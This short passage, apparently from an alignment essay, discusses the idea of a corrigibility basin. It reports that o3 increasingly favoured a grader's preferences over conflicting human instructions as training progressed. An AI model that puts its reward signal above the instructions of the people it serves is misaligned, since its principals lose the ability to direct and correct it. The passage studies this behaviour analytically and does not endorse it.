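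In the closest evidence from current models, o3 increasingly favoured the grader's preferences over conflicting human instructions as training went on. A basin around corrigibility would produce the opposite trend. But that training wasn't designed to create corrigibility, so the result shows only that ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't reliably produce it.
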